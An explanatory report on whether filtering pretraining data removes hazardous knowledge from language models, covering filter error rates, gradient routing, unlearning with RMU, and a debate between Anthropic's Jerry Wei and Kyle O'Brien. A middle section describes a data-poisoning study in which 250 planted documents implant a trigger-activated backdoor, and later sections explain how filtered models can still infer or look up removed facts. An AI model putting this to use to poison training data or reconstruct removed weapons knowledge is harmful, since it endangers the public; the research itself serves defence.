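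The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and personal data and plan to add filters for individual harms. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the improvement in the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) to the composition of the pretraining data. That could include filtering, but the statement does not show that OpenAI removed any hazardous subject.

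O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found no developer that explained precisely what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had measured success. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that companies keep their pretraining methods secret because of competition and copyright concerns. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. Without a catch rate or an estimate of how much hazardous text was in the original data, outsiders cannot work out how many dangerous documents remained in any of these models' training data.

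## What missed documents can still teach a model

O'Brien and colleagues found that their word screen caught about 98% of the documents in the target domain and missed about one in fifty. Whether a model can learn a fact from the missed documents depends partly on how many of them state it.

### How many documents about a fact survive

Suppose that k documents in the training data name the architect of Harrowmere's bridge, and that the filter has a 2% chance of missing each one, regardless of what it does with the others. The chance that at least one gets through is:

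P(at least one survives) = 1 − 0.98^k

On average, k/50 documents get through.

| Documents stating the fact | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that exactly one survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 27% | 2 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 20 |

Filtering therefore makes common facts rare, and makes it much more likely that a fact appears in only one document. If a fact appears in ten documents and at least one gets past the filter, exactly one does 91% of the time.

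Filtering may only modestly reduce a model's recall of well-documented facts. In the BLOOM models that Kandpal and colleagues tested, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for each tenfold drop in relevant documents. At that rate, a filter that cut the documents about a fact from 10,000 to 200 would lower accuracy from about 55% to 38%.

A task that requires several facts is harder to learn from the documents the filter missed. Suppose the task requires five facts and the model can learn each from one surviving document, which is a generous assumption given the evidence on single exposures. If 50 documents state each fact, the chance that all five facts survive filtering is about 10%. If only ten documents state each fact, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

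A more accurate filter helps in the same way as having fewer documents to catch. With a catch rate of 99.8%, a fact that appears in 100 documents would get past the filter 18% of the time instead of 87%.

### Why a filter's mistakes cluster

The formula assumes that a filter's mistakes are unrelated, but a filter tends to miss similar documents together. A classifier gives nearly the same score to two copies of a page that differ by a few words. A word screen built from research papers can miss a whole forum whose members use everyday terms. Casper and colleagues say that filtering at scale is difficult partly because web text is in many languages, and a filter developed in English may miss most documents in another language.

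A good overall catch rate can hide such gaps. Suppose 95% of the documents in a target domain have a conventional style, and the filter catches 99.5% of those. The other 5% are informal, and the filter catches only 69.5% of them. The overall catch rate is still 98%. But a fact that appears only in ten informal documents has a 97% chance of getting past the filter in at least one of them, compared with 5% for a fact that appears only in ten conventional documents.

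In the extreme case, the filter either catches every document about a fact or misses them all. A fact with 300 documents then has a 2% chance of surviving, but if it does, all 300 documents remain. If the mistakes were unrelated, nearly every such fact would survive, in about six documents. The average number of missed documents is the same in both cases, but the clustered mistakes are probably more dangerous. In the English experiments of *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures, and six exposures would probably have had little effect.

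To find clusters of missed documents, a developer would have to measure the catch rate separately for each language, type of source and subtopic. Rathi and Radford describe the labels used to train their token classifier as "noisy in systematic ways", which suggests that the classifier's mistakes were not purely random.

### What labelling errors do to a filter

To test how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford deliberately made their medical token filter worse. Their best classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. They reversed a random share r of its decisions, which gives an error rate of:

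error rate = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

The last term accounts for reversals that correct a mistake. Reversing 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. At each error rate, the researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters and calculated the compute slowdown, which measures how much filtering slowed their learning of medicine.

Small increases in error made the filter much less effective. The slowdown from filtering followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by about the same factor. Each additional mistake therefore weakened the filter less than the one before.

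Because the reversals were random, they let through isolated words from many medical passages. A real filter is more likely to miss a whole passage, which may state a complete fact. The experiment shows that accuracy matters, but it does not test the clustered mistakes that a developer would face.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, so that the filter removes anything slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that, for large enough models, this improved the tradeoff between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. If a strict filter removes 99% of medical text and half of everything else, a large model can still learn most other subjects from the remaining half. However, stricter filters made the models worse at predicting all kinds of text.

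Stricter filtering works because large models can learn a lot from limited text. The same ability should help them learn medicine from the 1% that remains after filtering, which also supports the worry about missed documents.

Good labels may also be hard to get for some subjects. In one test, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave each token the label of its document or sentence. Filters trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse, although the gap was wider in larger models. In another test, a small classifier labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that labelled its data, but the larger document classifier was less accurate.

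Even a perfect document classifier would leave some of the text it is meant to remove in the training data, such as a paragraph about medicine on a page about travel. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score on web pages than their token classifier (0.94 versus 0.89), but filtering with it was less effective.

### How quickly loss falls when a filter misses text

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed documents in a simpler setting, where they knew the correct label for every text. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on about 1.2 billion tokens of short stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the target domain, and they varied the percentage of Spanish stories that escaped the filter.

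The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a small percentage of the Spanish data, but that small percentage was still a lot of text. Shilov and colleagues give 20% of the Spanish data as 144 million tokens, so 1% is about 7.2 million. If a story is 300 tokens long, a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish data missed about 24,000 stories.

Those stories also share grammar and common words, so learning from one helps the model predict the others. Unrelated facts do not reinforce one another in this way. The experiment is good evidence that a seemingly excellent filter can miss enough text for a model to learn some of a language, but much weaker evidence that a model can learn a fact that appears in one missed document.

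### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the target domain in a small part of its weights, then delete that part, so they don't rely on a filter to find everything. They build on the method introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, any text can adjust any of the model's weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the text, which lets a developer control which weights learn from which text.

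Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. In the Spanish experiment, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which carry information between positions in a text, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units, which process the information at each position. The training program then handled each text according to its label:

- Text with a Spanish label adjusted only the reserved weights.
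- For text with an English label, the program switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to predict English without them.
- Text without a label trained the whole model in the usual way. This group included the Spanish stories that the classifier had missed, along with most of the English ones.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method can work despite missed documents because the reserved weights start to specialize in Spanish early. When the model trains on a Spanish story without a label, the largest relative adjustments go to the weights that already help predict Spanish. Cloud and colleagues proposed this effect and called it absorption. Shilov and colleagues found evidence for it by measuring the size of the adjustments. The evidence is incomplete because training on Spanish and English text adjusted the other weights by similar amounts.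 Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the adjustments matters as well as their size.

To measure how much Spanish remained after the deletion, they calculated leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / Spanish tokens the classifier missed

When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because nothing prevents the model from learning from the missed text.

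Leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, so SGTM may work even better in larger models. That is a long extrapolation, since a trillion-parameter model is more than 15,000 times the size of the largest one in this comparison. Leakage is also an average over a whole language, so a low value does not guarantee that the model lost every fact from the missed documents.

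In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They did not add labelling errors, because articles on medicine and chemistry already contain some biology. They compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a higher figure means the method removed more knowledge.

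| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A figure of 95% means a 20-fold compute slowdown, and 99% means a 100-fold one. SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to related subjects than the strict filter. But the simple biology filter had much of the same effect with little damage, and it improved general knowledge because the model trained on other articles in place of those it removed.

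These tests favoured every method in some ways. Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, while weapons-related material probably makes up a much smaller share of the web. The models were also too small to score meaningfully on WMDP. Shilov and colleagues caution that the biology filter's good result may not carry over to the most advanced models, which could learn from the few documents the filter missed.

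### What 250 poisoned documents can teach a model

Some evidence for this warning comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. A successful attack created a backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

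At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned existing models. In each case, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data.

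Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Suppose 250 missed documents are enough to teach a model something dangerous. If the training data contain 20,000 target documents, the filter must catch more than 98.75% of them. If a larger model trains on 22 times as much text, with 22 times as many target documents, the filter must catch more than 99.94%.

This arithmetic is sound if missed documents affect a model in the same way as poisoned ones, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. All 250 poisoned documents taught the model the same simple rule, whereas a filter that catches 98% of documents would miss 250 about a single fact only if there were about 12,500 to begin with. The rule was also easy to satisfy, because any gibberish counted as a success, while only one name is correct for the architect of Harrowmere's bridge. Even so, the model needed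 more than 100 documents to learn the rule, which is evidence against the idea that one document is normally enough.

The effect of poisoning can also fade. After Souly and colleagues stopped adding poisoned examples to Pythia's training data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 more training steps. The rate depended on how they had mixed the examples into the data. Chang and colleagues measured similar forgetting for facts.

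In one respect, a real document could be easier to learn from than random tokens, which have no connection to anything else in the training data. A scientific article builds on ideas that the model may already know from other sources. If the model has almost learned an answer, a few more exposures could be enough. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

Their results also provide little evidence that larger models learn from fewer documents. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text had little effect on the two smaller model sizes, so differences in that amount probably did not cancel out a large advantage in the bigger models. The 13-billion-parameter models therefore seem to have needed roughly as many documents as the 600-million-parameter ones. But Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of documents, so they would not have noticed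 if the minimum had fallen from 240 in the smallest models to 110 in the largest.

### Whether filtering could weaken in very large models

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could be U-shaped. The filtered model would fall further behind as both models grow, then start to catch up once it is large enough to learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter missed. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters to test this.

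Several findings make a reversal plausible. Larger models learned more from the same number of exposures in experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues, which found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so the filter missed more medical tokens in total, but the gap still widened. In *LMEnt*, increasing model size to 1 billion parameters barely changed recall of the rarest facts. These experiments all used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so they don't rule out a reversal at that scale.

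Evidence from larger models is difficult to interpret. Casper and colleagues list gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters, as a case in which filtering was ineffective. A simpler explanation than size is that OpenAI only halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, though size may have contributed. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that filtering a whole field of science gives more durable protection than filtering a niche topic. This fits the clustering problem, since documents outside a narrow topic may state the same facts.

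A filtered model could also become dangerous without any reversal. Compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and both can improve as they grow. Rathi and Radford's largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, so training it took roughly 870 times as much compute. Document filtering slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of 30, so it learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 29 times the smallest model's compute. It would therefore have learned more medicine than the smallest model even if filtering had not slowed the smallest model at all.

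Filtering can therefore become more effective by this measure even as each new filtered model has more knowledge of the target domain than the last. A developer who wants to keep a model below a certain level of capability would have to test the model's capability directly, because a large slowdown does not guarantee that it stays below that level.

### What the recent fall in pretraining loss adds

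Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham estimated from them that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February 2026. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that these figures use natural logarithms. A fall of 0.156 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17%, compared with about 2% for a fall of 0.022.

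If the faster fall happened because newer models learn more from each document, it would be a reason to make filters more accurate. But more computing power, more text or better text could also explain it, and Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart does not show how much computation went into each model.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation for the timing of most of the acceleration. In this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. That would be a one-time catch-up, though some of the research could still have improved how much models learn from each document. gw treats this as the default explanation unless there is a better one, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

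An earlier experiment suggests that better data may matter more than better learning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, while newer models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains from newer models and methods could include learning more from each document, but the experiment did not test this separately. The training runs were also tiny by commercial standards and ended before the acceleration at OpenAI.

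Missed documents could still be harmful even if training data improved. For example, a developer that used a language model to reword its training text could turn one missed document into many differently worded versions, which would make its facts easier to learn.

The loss figures may also be unreliable. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. It also reports researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though the blogger doubts this.

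Even an accurate loss curve would show only part of what models can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and much of the progress between them came from later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve of loss falling over time for Anthropic's models. He considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

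None of these figures indicates whether a model learned something from a document it saw once or from thousands of similar ones. A company could measure this by inserting the same invented facts a known number of times into the training data of an older and a newer model, then comparing how many exposures each model needs to answer questions about them.

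## What a filtered model can still infer or look up

A model may still be able to infer or look up a fact after a filter has removed every page that states it. Suppose a developer deletes every page that says who designed Harrowmere's bridge. One remaining page says that the bridge's architect also designed the corn exchange in Pellworth, and a guide to Pellworth says that Ilse Varnholt designed the corn exchange. Neither page states the deleted fact, so a filter looking for it would keep both, but a model that learned from both could work out that Varnholt designed the bridge. The model could also read her name in a local history that a user pastes into the prompt or that it finds with a search tool, even if it learned nothing about Harrowmere in training.

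### Joining facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the simplest version of this inference. They fine-tuned four models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the commercial model GPT-4o, on invented facts about couples and cities. For example, they trained a model on "Russ is married to Hay" and, in a separate example, on "Hay was born in Showing", then asked it where Russ's spouse was born.

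The models trained on 693 such pairs of facts, each in many wordings. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained on answering the joined question. The test used the other 243, for which the models had trained only on the separate facts.

All four models learned the individual facts very well. If they could write out the steps (Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing), they usually got the joined question right. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Other ways of supplying the facts made immediate answers easier:

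| Where the two facts came from | Immediate answers to the joined question |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training examples | No better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and separately learns what follows when the name appears in a question, without connecting the two. When the model writes the name down, the answer becomes part of the text it reads next. The researchers tried to get the same effect without writing, first by making the model store the two facts in the right order across its layers and then by training it to represent the missing name internally, but neither method worked.

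The experiment in the last row of the table most resembles a filter missing a document, because a missed document adds something new to a large stock of established knowledge. Models learned a fictional person's favourite programming language and then answered questions about the language, such as who created it. They recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the established ones about 65% of the time. If they had always combined the facts they could recall, they would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly. They scored about a third of that when they answered without first writing out any reasoning.

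Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they probably have little trouble combining facts. Recalling every fact is harder. If a task needs five facts and a model has a 90% chance of recalling each, it recalls all five 59% of the time. If it has only a 5% chance of recalling one of them, because a single document stated it, the figure drops to about 3%. Balesni and colleagues' models didn't have this problem because they had trained on every fact many times.

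### Working out something that no document states

A harder kind of inference uses many hints, none of which contains the answer. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) investigated whether a model could use evidence left in other documents to reconstruct a fact censored from its training data.

In one experiment, researchers hid five well-known cities behind code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a commercial model that is now several generations old, on the approximate distances and directions between these places and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model saw each example once, and there were 5,045 examples for each hidden city. It then answered questions about each hidden city's name, country and local food more accurately than a baseline designed to account for lucky guesses. No training example mentioned these facts, but the distances together implied, for example,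 that City 50337 was Paris.

In other experiments, models estimated how biased a coin was after training on the results of individual flips, and described a mathematical function after training on pairs of inputs and outputs. The results were unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave both, which suggests that stronger models infer more.

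These experiments made the task easier than it would be in a filtered web collection. Every hint about Paris used the same code name, whereas real hints about a deleted fact would be scattered among other subjects and might use different names for the same thing. Some questions had up to 32,000 relevant training examples, although the researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work. GPT-3.5 also already knew about Paris, including its food and location, so it had to match a new name to a familiar city, which is easier than discovering a fact never stated in its training data.

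*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes findings from other research that models can describe a behaviour they learned only from examples, and that they absorb more from a source when other training data support its claims. If the second finding also holds in pretraining, a model may learn more from a document that the filter missed when other pages on the same website agree with the rest of the data.

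### Whether harmless data can produce a dangerous ability

None of these experiments shows a model reconstructing hazardous knowledge from text that passed a filter. Whether a model can do this in practice is one of the open problems that Casper and colleagues list. They also note that no theory reliably predicts which abilities will emerge from a given set of training data.

A classifier looks for text about the target domain, but text on other subjects may also improve a model's ability in that domain. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this weakness in their filter and suggest that developers might instead select data by measuring its influence on the ability they want to prevent. For now, the problem seems limited in small models. The filtered models in their study and in *Deep Ignorance* stayed near chance on some tests of the removed subject, despite training on other scientific text. However,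 these tests mainly measured knowledge, and models of this size are poor at the long chains of reasoning they might need to reconstruct what was removed.

Some of the best evidence on what a model can infer from permitted data comes from models trained on protein sequences, which are chains of chemical units that a model can learn to predict much as a language model predicts words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins in the data, then tested how well they ranked the effects of mutations. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models' scores on viral proteins improved by only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' scores. On other proteins, the two improved by almost the same amount.

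The larger filtered models had therefore learned something about viral proteins from the rest of biology, though much less than they would have learned from viral data. The estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap on viral proteins, but it also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. These scores measure how well a model predicts the properties of proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how they relate to a person's ability to cause harm.

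### Text supplied when someone uses the model

Filtering a model's training data does not restrict what the model can read in its prompt. To find out how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the target domain and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once without the abstracts ("closed-book") and once with them ("open-book").

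Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book test. The filtered models had learned to read scientific English from the rest of their data, which was enough to find an answer in a passage. In the Harrowmere example, a model that has never encountered the town can still name the architect if it is given the page.

This is a test of reading, though, and the researchers designed it to be easy once the model had the passage. Applying new information to a task is much harder. *CL-bench* (2026) measured this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to know from training. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the figure no longer shows what is possible, but it does show that a model can have a text in its prompt and still fail to use it. A filtered model might do even worse on such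 tasks because it also lacks the background knowledge that makes a specialist text easy to follow, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test that.

Hints in a prompt are also less useful than a direct statement. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on thousands. Reasoning in writing about the examples would probably have helped the model, but the researchers did not allow it.

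O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing if the text is easy to find and understand, but less so if the person would not know what to search for or could not follow a technical paper without an explanation. A capable model helps with both problems, and the test with ready-made abstracts did not measure either kind of help.

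Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if advanced models can learn a subject from a few search results. A model without stored knowledge of the subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give a monitoring system more to detect. Balesni and colleagues' results support this for facts learned separately, which their models could rarely combine without writing out the steps. This advantage exists only where someone is monitoring the model.

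### The disagreement between Jerry Wei and Kyle O'Brien

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was the wrong approach for chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that filtering has one major advantage, which is that nobody can get dangerous knowledge out of a model that lacks it, even by tricking the model or stealing its weights.

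Anthropic found that removing only text directly about biological and chemical weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do in biology and chemistry. It also tried broader filtering, but the results were mixed and not reassuring enough. It relies instead on classifiers that check what goes into and comes out of its models. Jerry Wei thought that more research could have improved the broader filtering, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry and make models much less useful for science. He was not sure the reduction in risk would justify that loss. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools.

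Jerry Wei gave no figures. The nearest published results from Anthropic come from Chen and colleagues, whose narrow filter cut a model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP by a third. They also noticed that overly aggressive filtering hurt performance most in chemistry and biology. Both findings fit Jerry Wei's account. At the setting they chose, however, Chen and colleagues measured no significant loss in those subjects, and they presented the result as a success.

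Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed Jerry Wei's account but replied that it left out too much for anyone to draw a conclusion from it. He wanted to know:

- how much dangerous knowledge the filters had removed compared with neighbouring, legitimate knowledge
- whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering
- whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or made up for the loss with later training
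- whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic had run the experiments at all, or extrapolated from simpler ones

The question about replacements came from his own project, where adding more general biology in place of the deleted documents had prevented most of the damage to legitimate knowledge.

O'Brien is right that outsiders cannot check the claim, but his own results do not refute it. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered only 45% of MMLU questions correctly. It never had advanced research skills for a filter to remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a broad filter would weaken a model that working biologists use. O'Brien described the knowledge his filtered models kept as college-level, while Jerry Wei was concerned about help with life-science research.

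O'Brien also proposed that a developer pretrain one model on filtered data, release it to nearly all users, and give registered scientists a copy trained further on the removed material. Jerry Wei's objection about lost science would then apply mainly to people who need advanced biology but cannot access the copy.

O'Brien's case is strongest for open-weight models. Anthropic can check every exchange with a model that runs on its own servers. Casper and colleagues explain that anyone who downloads a model can switch off such checks, and that the developer cannot monitor how people use it or take it back. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Even a filter with a modest effect may be worth having for such a model,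 because most alternatives stop working once the weights are public.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with the company AE Studio that used a form of gradient routing to give a model a removable set of extra neurons for each of four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a set removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering would have. A single training run therefore produced 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects, which would make O'Brien's two-version proposal cheaper to carry out.

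Anthropic has not used the method in any of its released models, and the tests measured next-token prediction instead of performance on practical tasks. Anthropic also concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or removable neurons to separate them, which is close to Jerry Wei's original objection.

### Why broad filters seem to work better than narrow ones

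Rathi and Radford filtered out a whole field, medicine, and found a much larger effect than Chen and colleagues, who removed only text about weapons. The studies used different models, filters and tests, so the comparison is rough, but there are good reasons to expect broader filtering to have a larger effect.

A narrow filter leaves the surrounding material in place. In the Harrowmere example, deleting the pages that name the bridge's architect leaves the two pages that together imply the name. A filter that removed everything about architecture in the region would delete those two pages as well. Scientific subjects have many such connections, because a specialized result usually depends on methods and principles that also appear in ordinary textbooks.

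The boundary of a narrow topic is also harder for a classifier to find. A paper on a common laboratory method may contain just one paragraph that belongs to the target domain. With a broad target, that paper and similar ones are well inside the boundary, so a small error in placing it matters less.

*Deep Ignorance* fits this explanation better than it first appears to. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a narrow set of topics, but most of the web documents their word screen removed were probably about something else, so in practice the filter was fairly broad. Some of its success may have come from the biology it deleted by mistake, and a more precise filter might have been less effective. That would reconcile much of what O'Brien found with what Jerry Wei reported.

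A narrow filter can also look weaker than it is. If it removes one topic and the test covers twenty, even complete success on that topic barely changes the score. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing filters of different widths on separate groups of viruses. Their broadest filter removed 42 times as many protein sequences as their narrowest, but in models with 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Most of the effect was on proteins from viruses that infect humans, which both filters removed.

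The narrow filters mostly affected what the models knew about the removed virus families, with little effect on the others. The models had evidently learned about each family mainly from that family's own data, so removing the data worked even though closely related data remained. The success of narrow filtering seems to depend on whether a model can infer the removed information from the remaining data. Proteins from different virus families may reveal less about one another than papers in the same science do.

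### When one isolated document matters

Removing a document the filter missed makes little difference if other permitted documents imply what it states, because a capable model can work out the content from them. Removal also makes little difference if the document is easy to find online and the model can search. Anyone who already has a copy can put it in the prompt.

A document that the filter misses matters most when its content can't be inferred or found elsewhere. Suppose a builder's notebook records the depth of the piles under Harrowmere's bridge, and the only website that published the notebook has since closed. A model could use general engineering knowledge to infer a range of depths but not the exact figure. If it had memorized the figure, most people might be able to get it only from that model.

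Such a fact is also among the hardest to learn from a single exposure, because nothing else the model has learned helps it predict that particular number. A fact the model could almost predict takes much less training to learn, but a document that states it adds less to what the model could have worked out on its own.

The most worrying documents are probably those that supply a fact the model can partly infer but could not settle by inference or search. If a model's general knowledge narrows the architect of the bridge down to two people, one exposure to such a document could be enough to settle which of them it names. A filter that judges each document by its subject cannot pick out these documents, because their effect depends on what the model has learned from everything else.

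## Whether knowledge can be removed after training

A developer may find hazardous knowledge in a model that has already been trained. Pretraining again on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove the knowledge by fine-tuning. This kind of unlearning can bring a model's scores on tests of that knowledge close to chance, but most of the evidence suggests that it hides the knowledge and leaves it in the weights.

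### How RMU works

Researchers often compare unlearning methods against Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP. When a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. RMU trains the model to scramble its activations for text in the target domain and keep its activations for other text unchanged.

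The method needs a sample of target text, a sample of retained text and a frozen copy of the original model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes its two objectives, which in simplified notation are:

target loss = ‖new activations on target text − c × u‖²

retained loss = ‖new activations on retained text − original activations on retained text‖²

total loss = target loss + α × retained loss

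The double bars with a 2 stand for squared distance. The direction u is random and stays fixed during training, c sets how far the activations move, and α sets how strongly the training protects other knowledge.

Suppose a developer applies RMU to pages about Harrowmere. When someone asks about the bridge, one of the middle layers now produces much the same meaningless pattern as for any other text about the town. The later layers cannot recover the question from this pattern, so the model does not answer "Varnholt". The weights that connect her name to the bridge may still be there, because Li and colleagues adjusted only three layers and left most of the model unchanged.

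An early version of the method used a less random target, moving the activations in the direction that separates "You are an expert at" a subject from "You are a novice at" it. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In a 34-billion-parameter model, biology accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 69.0%.

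Average MMLU scores fell only slightly, but scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia articles as the retained text, so the training did little to protect harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

### Why an isolated document is hard to unlearn

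RMU needs sample text about the knowledge to be removed, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen sample removes too little or too much. They trained on research papers about the topics of the WMDP questions, but not on the questions themselves. The model still became worse at answering the questions, so a developer does not have to list every fact in a domain.

Knowledge from a document that a filter missed is harder to remove by unlearning. The developer will probably collect unlearning examples with the same word lists and classifiers that missed the document, so the examples will lack similar text. Suppose the only page that names Varnholt is a chatty post about a cycling holiday, while the unlearning examples are all architectural histories. Unlearning may block a formal question about the bridge, because the question resembles the histories, but the model may still name Varnholt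 when someone asks about the holiday.

How far the effect spreads depends on the method. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) compared RMU with gradient difference, which raises the loss on target text while lowering it on retained text. RMU worked better when the unlearning text was related to the test facts but did not necessarily contain them. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) argues that most unlearning research assumes a complete list of what to forget, and that the results generalize poorly to harmful questions outside the list. It proposes a method that does not need such a list.

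Checking the result is also difficult, because a developer who does not know that a document exists cannot write a question about it.

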